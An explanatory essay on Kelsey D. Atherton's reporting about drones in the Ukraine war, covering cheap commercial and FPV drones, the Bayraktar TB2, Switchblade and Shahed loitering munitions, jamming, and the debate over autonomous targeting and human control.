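# Kelsey D. Atherton's reporting on drone warfare in Ukraine

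## Kelsey D. Atherton's coverage and the spread of cheap drones

Kelsey D. Atherton is a US journalist who covers military technology, especially drones, for a general readership. A drone is an aircraft with no crew on board. A remote pilot or onboard software flies it, or it follows a programmed route. Atherton started at Popular Science in February 2013 and was a staff writer there from October 2016 to September 2017. Popular Science's author page, *Kelsey Atherton*, also lists two years at C4ISRNET, a defence industry trade publication. From 2022 Atherton wrote about the war in Ukraine for Popular Science, the Center for Public Integrity and MIT Technology Review.

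Atherton lives in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and uses a method that works well from a distance. An article typically starts from an official announcement or a video, explains what the machine does and how that type of machine developed, and then quotes an analyst who assesses the claim. Three articles are the most relevant to the small and medium drones used in this war: one from March 2022 on drone footage, one from May 2023 on explosions over the Kremlin, and one from August 2023 on a Ukrainian bomber drone. They are based on government statements, published video, other reporters' findings and analysts' comments. None includes a scene or an interview from Ukraine, and nothing in them suggests that Atherton travelled there to report them.

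Kullab (2023), in *How Ukraine soldiers use inexpensive commercial drones on the battlefield*, reported for the Associated Press from the front in the Luhansk region, where soldiers in a basement watched a Russian armoured vehicle idling on a supply road until the picture suddenly vanished from the operator's screen. Journalists who work from public material, as Atherton does, seldom see such moments because few soldiers post the flights on which they lost the picture. Atherton's distance from the front allows comparison with other wars and earlier weapons, which gives the coverage most of its value.

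### The war and its drones

Ukraine had fought a smaller war against Russian-backed separatists in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, before Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. Eighteen months later, neither air force controlled the sky, and both armies used drones for much of the scouting and bombing that crewed aircraft could not safely do.

The Bayraktar TB2, made by the Turkish company Baykar, is the largest of the drones that became well known early in the war. It looks like a small aeroplane, carries laser-guided bombs under its wings and returns to base. Its camera sends video to a ground station, where the crew picks a target and either bombs it or passes its position to the artillery.

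A commercial quadcopter is a much smaller, four-rotor camera drone that anyone can buy in a shop. The best-known example is the Mavic, made by the Chinese firm DJI. Quadcopters steady themselves in the air, so soldiers can learn to fly them quickly. Both armies use them to look over the next treeline, correct artillery fire and drop grenades.

An FPV (first-person-view) drone is harder to fly, because the pilot steers using live video from a camera in its nose. FPV drones come from racing and film-making. The attack version carries an explosive and the pilot crashes it into the target, so each successful attack destroys one drone. Factory-made weapons such as the US Switchblade work similarly, as do the much longer-range, Iranian-designed Shahed-type drones that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities.

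### The case for "good enough"

Atherton made the argument about cheap drones most fully in a 2023 MIT Technology Review feature, *Mass-market military drones have changed the way wars are fought*. The argument is mostly economic. Drone warfare spread because many more buyers could get drones, and the drones did not have to be very good.

The feature opens with a clip that Azerbaijan's military released on 27 September 2020, the day the country went to war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. The blue-tinted footage, recorded by a TB2, shows a spinning radar dish under a crosshair before it disappears in smoke. In this opening, which the blog Dronestagram reposted, Atherton writes that the TB2 succeeded because the US government refused to export its high-end Predator family of drones and Baykar's aircraft filled the gap.

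Low prices also helped drones spread. Atherton put the US-made Reaper at $28 million and the TB2 at about $5 million, so one Reaper costs more than five TB2s. The TB2 was cheap enough that private citizens in Lithuania ran crowdfunding campaigns to buy them for Ukraine. Atherton also covered consumer drones. The DJI Mavic, which estate agents use to film houses, had turned up in fighting in Burkina Faso and the Donbas, and observers had spotted other DJI models in Syria since 2013. Smaller nations had used "cheap, good-enough drones" that no export rule held back to gain a kind of air power that only great powers used to have.

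In the same month, the magazine put the subject on its list of ten breakthrough technologies, with a shorter entry, *Mass-market military drones* (2023). Most of the familiar TB2 figures come from this entry. Atherton's name does not appear with it, so the figures are the magazine's. The TB2 flies at up to 138 miles per hour, stays aloft for 27 hours by Baykar's account, and has a communication range of around 186 miles. The radio link, rather than endurance, limits how far the aircraft can operate from its crew. Even at half its top speed, it would cover about 1,860 miles in 27 hours, ten times that range. Ukraine bought six TB2s in 2019 for operations in the Donbas.

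MIT Technology Review acknowledged in its list entry that the Reaper is more capable than the TB2, but called the TB2's availability the most important thing about it. The entry ended with a warning that such weapons would take "an increasingly horrible toll" on civilians around the world. Atherton's feature carries a similar warning under its headline, about cheap drones being used for wholesale slaughter as well as targeted killing. Baykar nevertheless reposted the list entry on its own website. The magazine wrote that Turkey used the drones "against Kurds in 2016", but the words "against Kurds" are missing from Baykar's copy.

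### What a strike video can prove

Much of the TB2's fame rested on video, and Atherton had explained why that was a problem ten months earlier, in an article for the Center for Public Integrity, a US investigative newsroom. The article begins with a clip that Russia's defence ministry tweeted on 4 March 2022, eight days into the invasion, purporting to show a Russian-made Orion drone striking targets in the Donetsk region. By then Ukrainians had turned the TB2 into what Atherton called a mechanical folk hero, with its own song, released online on 1 March. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the US Center for Naval Analyses, told Atherton that Russia was releasing its clips carefully, to compete with the "Bayraktar narrative".

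Armies classify drone footage by default, so any public clip is there because somebody decided to release it. Atherton gave an older example from 2008, when the Israeli military published video of a strike in Gaza on what it described as operatives moving missiles. Releasing the video was one way to contest evidence that the strike had targeted civilians. Bendett cautioned that the clips on Twitter and TikTok show only a small part of the battlefield. In support, Atherton cited the analysts Michael Kofman and Leonid Nersisyan, who wrote of the 2020 Karabakh war that a social media feed full of drone video could persuade a viewer that drones dominated the war, when armour, artillery and rocket launchers still inflicted many of the casualties.

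Selective posting makes drone attacks look more successful than they are. Suppose a unit flies a hundred attacks, ten succeed, and it posts eight of the ten and none of the failures. Viewers see eight attacks and eight hits. In the spring of 2022, the available images also distorted the records of the two armies in opposite directions. Ukraine posted its strikes, while much of the public evidence on Russian drones came from photographs of wrecks. Anyone who counted only images would have concluded that Ukrainian drones reliably hit their targets while Russian drones usually crashed.

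A clip can show a journalist that a weapon exists and roughly how a crew uses it. If someone can work out the place and date, it can also show that a particular strike happened. It cannot give a success rate or show how much drones matter compared with artillery. The drone researcher Faine Greenwood's catalogue is a good example of using such material carefully. By March 2023, Greenwood had examined more than 1,000 cases of consumer drones in the war and could identify the model in half of them, Michigan Public (2023) reported. DJI made more than half of the identified drones, so more than a quarter of all the logged cases involved DJI drones. The true share could be far higher, and nobody can say how many flights went unfilmed.

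Atherton's feature partly shares the problem. It opens with a clip from the war that Kofman and Nersisyan had used as their warning. Although Atherton wrote with some distaste about the voyeurism of the camera, the feature still relies on the clip to show that the TB2 "revealed" a new kind of war. The price comparison is stronger evidence because it does not depend on which videos Azerbaijan chose to publish.

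In the 2022 article, Atherton also expected drones to serve mainly as scouts, sometimes armed, that find targets for "other, deadlier weapons". Atherton reported that experts expected both armies to rely more on commercial drones as their stocks of military ones ran down, provided the commercial models stayed on sale.

### Small drones in Popular Science

DJI built its business on camera drones, starting with the Phantom in 2013, and held about 70 per cent of the world market in 2025, according to CTC Sentinel (2025), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. In April 2022, after reports that both armies were using its products, the company suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine. It said it abhorred any use of its drones to cause harm, according to Gordon (2022) in the Fortune article *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia*.

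In August 2023, Atherton wrote about the SkyKnight drone in Popular Science's *Ukraine claims it built a battle drone called SkyKnight that can carry a bomb*. The Ukrainian defence ministry had announced the drone on Telegram with a photograph. From the photograph, Atherton described four arms with two rotors on each, a forward-facing camera, batteries strapped to the top and exposed wires. He took this appearance as a sign that its makers had put ease of assembly first. The drone carries a 2.5-kilogram bomb, three to five times the weight of a hand grenade. According to the ministry, a pilot who already knew DJI drones could learn to fly it in about a week. The ministry also advertised an automatic mode that keeps the drone flying towards a target the operator has selected, even after the radio link fails.

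The article also reports that Ukrainian forces were using a DJI Mavic to bomb trenches in 2018. The practice grew in scale after the full-scale invasion of February 2022. Atherton quoted Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, who wrote that many of Ukraine's drones, possibly most, were originally designed for businesses and hobbyists, and that Mavics remained among the most sought-after systems despite DJI's suspension. Bendett said Ukrainian forces were using many thousands of DJI and Autel drones.

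The ban is mixed evidence for the claim that cheap drones are free of export restrictions. A single company in Shenzhen could close its official sales channels to a country at war, and Atherton saw this as one reason domestic manufacture was important. But soldiers in the trenches still had Mavics after the ban. A product that shops all over the world sell to the public is far harder to control than a $28 million aircraft, which the US government can withhold because it knows who the buyers are.

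The SkyKnight article is imprecise in places. Atherton introduced the drone among machines that drop bombs but later wrote of "self-detonating drone weapons", which would destroy themselves, and the reader cannot tell which description is right. The performance claims come from the ministry itself. Bendett cautioned that Ukraine would have to make the SkyKnight in sufficient quantities before it could make a difference.

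FPV drones come up only in passing, when Bendett mentions that Russia was fielding more quadcopters and "FPV-type drones". Atherton's headlines in Popular Science's *More from Kelsey D. Atherton*, from roughly December 2022 to August 2023, cover tanks, mobile bridges, anti-air missiles, cluster munitions and the Switchblade, but none mentions FPV drones. The headlines are about arms that Washington was sending, while FPV drones came from workshops and volunteers and were not announced in Pentagon press releases.

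Atherton's other article on small drones, *Stunt or sinister* in Popular Science, covers the two that exploded over the Kremlin early on 3 May 2023. Atherton relied on two Radio Liberty reporters, Sergei Dobrynin and Mark Krutov, who had compared the available videos. They established that the drones arrived about 16 minutes apart from opposite directions, and that the first started a small fire on the roof of the Senate Palace while the second blew up in the air. Atherton did not claim to know who sent them, but found it odd to suggest that Russia had staged the attack, because doing so would have shown publicly that Russian air defences could not protect the capital.

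Atherton argued that the drones were meant to be seen. Small drones are poorly suited to assassination because wind pushes them off course, guards can intercept them, and they can fly for only minutes when carrying explosives, but they are good at exploding in full public view. Atherton compared the incident to the flight of Mathias Rust, the German amateur who landed a light aircraft in Red Square in May 1987 and embarrassed the Soviet air defences without hurting anyone. The reasoning is sound for an attack on a guarded palace but applies poorly to the front line, where the pilot may be a few kilometres from the target and a flight of a few minutes is long enough.

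### The TB2 fades and the FPV drone takes over

By mid-2024, the TB2, on which the argument had relied, was no longer the most important drone. Milasauskas and Jaškūnas (2024) wrote in *FPV drones in Ukraine are changing modern warfare* that the TB2 had played an eye-catching role in the initial stages of the invasion, but that FPV drones were by far the most prevalent type on the Ukrainian battlefield. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly reports that the TB2 can still collect intelligence with its sensors and long range, but that Ukraine has moved to smaller drones that cost about $1,000 each, many of them crowdfunded.

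Atherton had already identified the likely reason in the 2022 article, though the discussion there was about Russian drones. Russia had learned to use drones over Syria, where few modern air defences threatened them, and tactics developed in those conditions adapt badly to a large war against a modern army. The same applies to the Turkish TB2, which flies at 138 miles per hour. At $5 million, it was cheap compared with a Reaper but still far too expensive to lose every week.

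So the principle in the MIT Technology Review feature has outlived its main example. If a low price and easy supply matter more than performance, then something much cheaper than the TB2 should push it aside, and that is what happened. The Economist's *How racing drones are used as improvised missiles in Ukraine* put one FPV attack model at $700, against around $75,000 for a Switchblade, and mentioned a Ukrainian activist who was raising money for 500 drones at $351 each. Most of these drones can miss and the sums still work. If one in ten hits, each hit with the $700 model costs $7,000 in aircraft. Against a Switchblade that never missed, the FPV drone would lose its price advantage only if fewer than one in a hundred got through. (The comparison leaves out the pilots' training and the differences in range and warhead.)

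The standard for a "good enough" drone has risen, however. European Security & Defence's *Beyond the drone line* (2025) describes FPV drones as firmly established, low-cost alternatives to purpose-built guided munitions, but also finds a shift towards more sophisticated technology over the preceding year. It quotes Iaroslav Kalinin, who saw both armies moving on from "easy and dirty" solutions. Jamming has driven part of this shift, and some crews now steer their drones through a fibre-optic cable. A $700 drone is wasted if it cannot reach its target, so performance matters again even for cheap drones.

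The share of losses that drones cause would be a better measure of their importance than price or prevalence, but it is hard to establish. Some percentages count soldiers killed and wounded while others count vehicles destroyed, and an army that counts its own hits has reasons to count generously. Drones also work together with other weapons. If a quadcopter finds a tank, a shell disables it and an FPV drone burns it out an hour later, three crews can claim the same tank. Milasauskas and Jaškūnas's judgement concerns how common FPV drones are, which does not establish how much they destroy, and a percentage for 2025 or 2026 is best not used without a named estimator and a stated unit. Atherton's forecast that drones would mostly find targets for deadlier weapons is hard to assess for the same reason, though the rise of the FPV drone counts against it because the drone itself is the weapon.

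Later reports support the warning about civilians. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, described a Russian "human safari tactic" against civilians in Ukrainian towns in RUSI's *In northern Ukraine, it was boy vs. Russian drone. The boy won*. Human Rights Watch has published a still from a drone video that a Russian military-affiliated Telegram channel posted on 31 October 2024, showing the moment before a quadcopter struck the car of a man named Vitaliy. The propaganda clip is now evidence against the people who posted it, a use of drone footage that Atherton's 2022 article did not consider. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025), in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse*, argue that the spread of drones has made civil wars longer, deadlier, easier to start and harder to end. Because they write about civil wars in general, their argument supports the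 magazine's worldwide warning more than it explains events in Ukraine.

Analysts disagree about whether cheap drones have changed who wins. In 2023 the strategist Edward Luttwak, mindful of earlier inflated hopes for new weapons, wrote that drones would not decide the outcome in Ukraine. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Killing machines* (2025) describes the 1930s belief that future wars would take place solely in the sky, and argues in response to Luttwak that two years on drones had undoubtedly changed the rules of war. Kunertova (2023) took a position between the two in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, writing that how far drones change the game depends on the game, and that armies should learn from Ukraine the value of having many different kinds.

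Luttwak and his critics are partly arguing about different things, since a weapon can change how every soldier moves and hides without winning the war for anybody. On this point Atherton's argument helps the sceptics more than it may seem to. If the main advantage of these drones is that anyone can buy or build them, the enemy can too. Azerbaijan benefited from the TB2 in 2020, but in Ukraine both armies fly Mavics and FPV drones, and each can cheaply copy any advantage the other finds. Luttwak's view fits that pattern, as does the evidence that drones have been an evolution in how the war is fought and have given neither army a decisive edge.

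## Loitering munitions: the Switchblade and the Shahed

On 4 August 2021, about six months before Russia's full-scale invasion, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published Atherton's essay *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*. Loitering munitions fall somewhere between drones and missiles. The publication date comes from *Swarmed States* (Manson, 2022), a policy brief that uses the essay's opening as its epigraph: "What if a missile could become more accurate by slowing down?"

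Atherton defined loitering munitions as autonomous missiles that can stay in the air for some time, identify a target and then attack it. Unlike an ordinary guided missile, a loitering munition can take off before anyone has found a target and search for one while in the air. How long it can loiter depends on its sensors and the kind of target it is searching for.

### A weapon built to find radars

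The first loitering munitions, in the 1980s, hunted air defences. Radar-guided missiles had become a cheap way to counter jet aircraft, and the United States lost more than 200 aircraft to them in Vietnam. American crews responded with "Wild Weasel" flights, in which a lead aircraft drew a missile battery's fire and tried to dodge it so that others could attack the battery. A loitering munition does both the searching and the attacking without risking a pilot. Radars are also easy for a machine to find, because they must transmit to work and a fairly simple receiver can recognise the signal. In 2020 Azerbaijan used loitering munitions against Armenia's older air defences, and could then attack tanks from the air with little risk of being shot down.

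Atherton explained the autonomy of loitering munitions by comparing two weapons that destroy missile sites. The HARM, an American homing missile, flies for about 4.5 minutes and 55 miles before detonating. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, can search for 2.5 hours, over thirty times as long, and travel more than 300 miles.

That difference affects who chooses the target. A missile that can fly for only four and a half minutes will probably be wasted unless its crew has good reason to think a radar is operating nearby. The crew has in effect picked the target, and the missile only homes in on it. Paul Scharre, whose book *Army of None* supplied Atherton's terms, calls this a semi-autonomous weapon. A unit can launch a Harpy without knowing of any particular radar, and the Harpy selects whichever one it finds. Scharre classes such weapons as fully autonomous because they "search for, decide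 to engage, and engage targets on their own", and no human can intervene. Flight time is only a clue to the distinction, because a weapon could fly for ten hours to a fixed address without selecting a target itself.

Atherton also compared the radar-hunting munition to an airborne mine. Both are explosives that respond to whatever their sensors detect, and the person who places them doesn't know exactly what will set them off. The treaty against anti-personnel landmines bans them partly because they cannot tell soldiers from civilians and partly because they can remain dangerous for decades. The second objection largely doesn't apply to a loitering munition, which runs out of fuel within hours. The first still does, and Atherton considered it crucial now that manufacturers were designing these weapons for targets other than radars. The comparison slightly understates the munition's danger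 in one respect, because a mine stays where it was laid, while a Harpy can fly hundreds of miles with the same uncertainty about what will set it off.

Atherton's essay uses Scharre's definition, which leaves no room for human intervention, but it also covers the Switchblade, which a soldier guides by video. The academic report *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* defines loitering munitions more loosely, as expendable uncrewed aircraft that can use sensor-based analysis to hover over, detect and explode into targets. This definition doesn't specify who or what decides to attack. According to a 2023 analysis on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, most manufacturers say an operator controls the use of force, while some hint that their weapons could attack without one. A weapon can therefore loiter without being autonomous in Scharre's sense, and a buyer may not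 know from the brochure how much of the decision the software can make.

### The Switchblade

Popular Science published Atherton's explainer, *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine*, on 22 March 2022, the month the US included the Switchblade in its military aid to Ukraine, and later updated the article. The Switchblade began as a scouting drone. In 2004 the US Army asked the manufacturer, AeroVironment, for a drone that an artillery crew could fire from a mortar barrel to inspect the damage from its shells. The programme achieved little, but it left the company with a tube-launched drone that sent back live video. Air Force special operations paid for an armed version from 2006, and the Army first deployed it in 2012. In Afghanistan an ambush could be over before aircraft arrived, and the Switchblade gave patrols a small missile they could carry.

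The Switchblade comes in two sizes. The Switchblade 300 weighs 5.5 pounds, fits in a backpack and has a range of just over 6 miles. It flies for 15 minutes, which Atherton called "barely enough to qualify it as a loiterer". Its small charge is meant for people and unprotected weapons such as mortars. The Switchblade 600 carries an anti-armour warhead. Its missile alone weighs 33 pounds and has a range of 25 miles. It flies for 40 minutes, about a quarter of the Harpy's search time.

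The Switchblade's operator plots a path on a map for the weapon to follow after launch, rather than piloting it like an FPV drone. During the flight, the operator indicates what the camera should look at, and the onboard computer flies the weapon there and keeps the target in view. Other drones can also send it a target's position. Atherton inferred from what the company had made public that object-recognition software "likely" helps with tracking.

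This is why Atherton called the Switchblade a weapon with autonomous features rather than an autonomous weapon in the strictest sense. The computer flies it and does much of the aiming, but a person decides what to hit. On Scharre's terms, that puts it in the same category as the HARM, even though it stays in the air minutes longer. Atherton did not think the label mattered much. The article quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher on military drones, who suggested setting aside the debate over definitions and considering whether operators know enough about the situation to decide on using force, and whether the weapon gives them enough control to take precautions.

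The Switchblade has an advantage in that its operator can call off an attack after launch, for example if a civilian walks into the area or the camera shows that the supposed tank is a school bus. Atherton contrasted this with the missiles of a high-flying Reaper, which nobody can turn around, and wrote that the Switchblade's operator could "in effect un-fire a missile already airborne".

Atherton added the condition that someone launching weapons in battle has to be both able and willing to watch the missile's video until it ends. Ability depends partly on the radio link, since losing it cuts off both the video and the means of sending the order. A patrol caught in an ambush, the situation the weapon was supposed to solve, may also have to shoot back or run for cover when it should be watching the screen. Willingness comes from training and orders, and AeroVironment cannot build it into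 the weapon.

The explainer gives some reason to doubt that operators will meet the condition. The time between launch and impact is so short, especially with the 300, that Atherton likened the operator to someone firing an anti-aircraft missile and trusting it to hit the right target. An operator who works that way has more or less stopped supervising. The clips that armies choose to release, such as Ukraine's May 2022 footage of a Switchblade attacking a Russian crew on top of their tank, will not show how often soldiers change their minds.

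Atherton also wrote that soldiers can recover a Switchblade after calling it off, and mentioned that the brochure for the 600 advertises a rechargeable battery. That is weak evidence that anyone can land and reuse an armed missile in the field. But the moral case for recall doesn't depend on reuse, because it is enough that the missile misses the school bus.

### Does a Shahed loiter?

The Shahed-136 is a difficult case because it descends from the Harpy, the weapon Atherton used to explain full autonomy. According to *Shahed-131 and 136*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Iran's Shahed Aviation Industries made the Shahed-131 by copying the Harpy and adding satellite navigation. The Shahed-136 is a version of the Shahed-131 with a larger frame and a stronger engine. It weighs 200 kilograms, has triangular wings and carries a warhead of up to 50 kilograms.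 Russia calls its version the Geran-2.

Before launch, a crew loads the route as a list of waypoints, each with a latitude, longitude and altitude, as Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes. A rocket booster launches the drone and drops away, a noisy piston engine takes over, and satellite navigation keeps the drone on course until it dives at the final coordinates. Nobody can pilot the basic model remotely, according to *Shahed-131 & -136 UAVs* from the Open Source Munitions Portal, an archive of weapons images.

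The basic Shahed fails the central part of Atherton's definition because it spends its whole flight travelling and never identifies a target. It would attack an empty field if its crew entered the field's coordinates. A 2,000-kilometre flight takes some eleven hours at its speed of about 180 kilometres an hour.

The basic Shahed is not an autonomous weapon in Scharre's sense either, because a person chooses the target location before launch. But its crew cannot call it off after launch. A Shahed aimed at a building 500 kilometres away takes nearly three hours to arrive, and an empty building can fill with people in that time. The basic Shahed therefore gives its crew less control than a Switchblade does, even though it has less autonomy than a Harpy.

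Writers disagree about what to call the Shahed, and some are inconsistent. Lauren Kahn used "loitering munition" in *Can Iranian Drones Turn Russia's Fortunes in the Ukraine War?*, a late 2022 explainer for the Council on Foreign Relations, but noted that the Shahed seemed unable to loiter for very long or change course. By 2026, Horowitz and Kahn were writing about long-range "one-way attack drones". The Kyiv Independent considered "loitering munitions" more accurate than "kamikaze drones". The Kyiv Post ranked the Shahed among the cheapest loitering munitions just after explaining that it follows a predetermined path.

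On the other side, Barrie (2022), in *Russia Deploys Iranian Drones*, called the Shahed a direct-attack munition and a "bargain-basement cruise missile". The Open Source Munitions Portal files it under guided missiles, and the CSIS profile calls it a one-way attack drone. The newsletter luftlage, in *Networking the Shahed*, gives the clearest reason for distinguishing the categories. A loitering munition has a camera, a link that sends video to the operator and another that returns commands, so it can attack moving targets. The original Shahed has none of these. For the basic model, these sources have the better argument, and Atherton's own definition supports it.

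Atherton seems never to have devoted an article to the Shahed. The Brookings essay lists Iran among the countries that make loitering munitions, but Iran did not officially unveil the Shahed-136 until that December. The often-repeated price of $30,000 and the statement that Russia had used Shaheds to attack civilians in Kyiv both come from MIT Technology Review's unsigned entry, *Mass-market military drones*.

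The reported price of a Shahed is consistent with most later estimates, which run from $20,000 to $50,000. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* (2025) used $35,000 and found that fewer than one Shahed in ten hits its target, so each hit takes more than $350,000 worth of drones. Misses are still useful to Russia because Ukraine has to respond to every drone. The Open Source Munitions Portal puts the price of one of the British missiles that Ukraine has reportedly fired at Shaheds at $225,000.

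The warning about civilians has also held up. A single Shahed killed at least nine people in a block of flats in Sumy on 30 January 2025. By March 2026 Russia had launched nearly 57,000 drones of this type at Ukraine, according to media counts cited by the Kyiv Post. Very little of this harm required a machine to choose a target, since Russian crews could use a list of coordinates.

### Faster, harder to jam and sometimes steerable

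Russia received its first Shaheds from Iran in August 2022 and later that year agreed a $1.75 billion deal to build them at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. *From Shahed to Geran*, a CSIS brief (Bondar and Errera, 2026), describes how workers there test improvised changes in combat, mass-produce the ones that work and drop the rest. A second factory, in Izhevsk, builds its own version to a higher standard.

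The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence estimated Russian output at about 10,000 drones a month, counting decoys and reconnaissance drones as well as attack drones. The total includes roughly 2,000 standard Geran-2s and 4,000 jet-powered drones. Nine days later the news agency UNN (2026) carried a lower figure for the jets, up to 3,000 a month, from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser known as Flash. Both figures are Ukrainian estimates of enemy production, so the gap between them is unsurprising. At the estimated rate, output of the standard model alone would exceed 6,000 in about three months, the number of drones Alabuga aimed to build in all of 2024.

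The jets fly at 400 to 500 kilometres an hour. Altman (2026) reports in *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* that the Geran-4 uses its speed and altitude to evade the low-cost interceptors Ukraine heavily depends on. Its speed takes the weapon further from Atherton's idea of a missile that gains accuracy by slowing down. At 450 kilometres an hour, the 500-kilometre flight lasts a little over an hour, and a faster drone has less time over any one place to look for a target.

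Better resistance to jamming does not make the Shahed a loitering munition either, because it only makes the drone more likely to reach the coordinates its crew entered. Ukraine disrupts the satellite signals that the drones use to navigate, and Russia has responded with multi-element antennas, which can suppress interference from several directions. The antennas don't always work, and Bondar and Errera cite a Ukrainian Air Force official who claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare neutralises nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks.

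The United States reverse-engineered the Shahed-136 to produce LUCAS, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, which US forces first used in February 2026, in Operation Epic Fury against Iran. The Shahed was itself a copy of an Israeli radar-hunting weapon. How to classify LUCAS depends on whether an operator or its software can pick a target during the flight, rather than on its ancestry.

Live data links are the change that matters most for the definition. In November 2023 Russia launched a Geran with a 4G modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail fin, along with two antennas and a portable power bank. More recent drones have carried mesh modems, which relay a signal from one aircraft to the next, extending the link far beyond the range of a single radio. In *China’s drone modem pipeline*, Zayakin and Ryan X (2026) examined a Chinese-made mesh modem from a Russian Gerbera, a cheap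 drone often used as a decoy. Posing as a Russian military supplier, they also obtained evidence that the manufacturer was willing to knowingly sell to Russian drone factories. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Equips Shaheds With Chinese Mesh Modems, Making Them FPV-Capable* cites Ukrainian sources who see the wreckage of one Shahed as a sign of a shift towards steerable versions. In *Russia’s New Geran-5 Long-Range Kamikaze Drone Could Be Air-Launched*, the defence site TWZ concludes that relayed links and onboard cameras are making one-way attack drones harder to distinguish from loitering munitions.

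A Shahed with a camera and a two-way link could fly to a district, send back pictures and let its operator choose a moving train as the target. A person would then identify its targets, as with a Switchblade, and it could just as reasonably be called a loitering munition. It would meet the "autonomous" part of Atherton's definition only if software chose the target. It is unclear how many of the Gerans that Russia builds each month have both a camera and a link, and the standard model remains in mass production.

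The same link could let a Russian operator call off an attack, which the basic Shahed never allowed. Atherton's condition that the operator be willing matters here, because an operator who sees a block of flats on the screen and continues the attack can no longer blame old coordinates. The link also gives Ukraine a new signal to jam. If the link fails near the target, the drone must rely on its stored coordinates or on software that can finish the attack without its operator.

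## Jamming, automated targeting and the risk of error

The pilot of an FPV drone depends on two radio links, one that carries commands to the drone and one that carries video back. Electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to block or deceive an enemy's communications and satellite navigation, can break either link. A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequency in use. When the jammer is near the target, it drowns out the commands sent to the drone, and if its signal reaches the pilot's receiver, it drowns out the video too.

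A jammer near the target has an advantage over a distant pilot because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance they travel. Suppose a pilot is 10 kilometres from a drone that is closing on a tank, and a jammer of equal power is on the tank, 500 metres from the drone. The pilot's signal travels twenty times as far, so the jammer's noise reaches the drone 400 times stronger than the commands do. The link therefore tends to fail over the last stretch, when the pilot needs it most. More power or a new frequency helps, but Euromaidan Press (2025) reported that frequencies can change within a day as each army looks for one that the other isn't jamming.

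Atherton explained hand-held jammers in Popular Science's *In photos*, apparently from 2023. The article shows American paratroopers in Croatia practising with the Dronebuster, a gun-shaped jammer. It can block the commands sent to a commercial quadcopter, which will then hover or fly home. The drone finds home by satellite navigation, and the Dronebuster can overwhelm those signals too. Soldiers could shoot at the drone instead, but their muzzle flashes would reveal their position to its camera. Atherton also cited a British think tank's estimate that the war in Ukraine was using up as many as tens of thousands of commercial drones a month, some of them through wear and flat batteries.

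An earlier article, published in spring 2022 by the Center for Public Integrity and Popular Science, covers a much larger jammer, the Russian Krasukha-4. Ukrainian forces had reportedly captured one, the size of a shipping container, about 30 miles from the centre of Kyiv. Atherton recalled that the United States had sent Ukraine hand-thrown Raven scouting drones in 2015 and that Russian systems had jammed them. An adviser to Ukraine's military later called the Ravens a vulnerability because they let the enemy see Ukrainian positions. The article ends by suggesting that the story of Russian electronic warfare, "so feared at the start of the invasion", was being rewritten. The capture gave engineers a look inside one machine, but jamming later became more important. By September 2025, virtually every unit in both armies jammed or spoofed drones, according to Washington Monthly (2025), and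 one Ukrainian battalion said it had brought down 198 in a night.

Jamming creates pressure to make drones autonomous. A remotely flown drone is useless without its radio link, and a rule that a person must approve the attack at the last moment fails too, because the approval travels over the same link. Onboard software can finish the attack without one. In the Brookings essay on loitering munitions, written before the invasion, Atherton discussed a proposal that a soldier should approve or reject each target, and wrote that this kind of control "undermines the military utility of these weapons" where communications fail, which is exactly where they would be most useful. Samuel Bendett later told Newsweek that the main goal of AI in these drones was to end their dependence on links to an operator and to satellites.

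Jamming is a strong argument against requiring human approval at the last moment. It is a weaker argument against approval a minute earlier, while the video is still clear, and it doesn't apply to drones whose link can't be jammed. The Russian and Ukrainian armies have both used earlier approval and links that can't be jammed.

### Keeping the pilot

The simplest way to avoid jamming is to stop using radio. A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable that carries commands and video as light. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* reports that both armies fly such drones, that they have a range of up to 10 kilometres, and that they cannot be jammed. The pilot sees the target until impact and can still turn the drone away. A unit can also jam radio signals around its own drone. A pilot from Ukraine's 110th Brigade told Euromaidan Press about missions in which fibre-optic drones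 struck after the unit had set out electronic warfare beacons. However, the drone has to carry its cable, so a longer flight needs a heavier reel, and the cable can snag or break.

The other answer is terminal guidance, in which onboard software steers the drone over the last stretch to a target that a person has usually already picked. The pilot marks an object in the video. The software stores what it looks like, finds it again in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture. It doesn't have to distinguish a tank from a tractor, because the pilot has already done that. If the link to the pilot then fails, the drone keeps steering towards the target. The automatic mode that Ukraine's defence ministry advertised for the SkyKnight in 2023 works this way.

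Plenty of evidence shows that terminal guidance is in use, although most of it comes from people with a stake in the technology. Axe (2026), in *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone*, reports that at least one Ukrainian company, Twist Robotics, tested such software before the summer of 2023. Hunder (2024), in *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems*, reports that by October 2024 a senior official was telling Reuters that Ukraine used dozens of home-grown systems. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* attributes the spread partly to the fact that companies develop the software separately and can fit it to many kinds of drone. In June 2026, pilots still flew their drones by hand and left only the last stretch to neural networks, according to Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*.

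In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot nicknamed Mex described a strike at 20 kilometres on what appeared to be a Russian tank, and said that "without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it". The guidance improved the aim but did not help identify the target. The press feature *Ukrainian Drones* offers some independent evidence of Russian use, reporting that Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that investigates arms, found AI-enhanced weapons among downed Russian drones.

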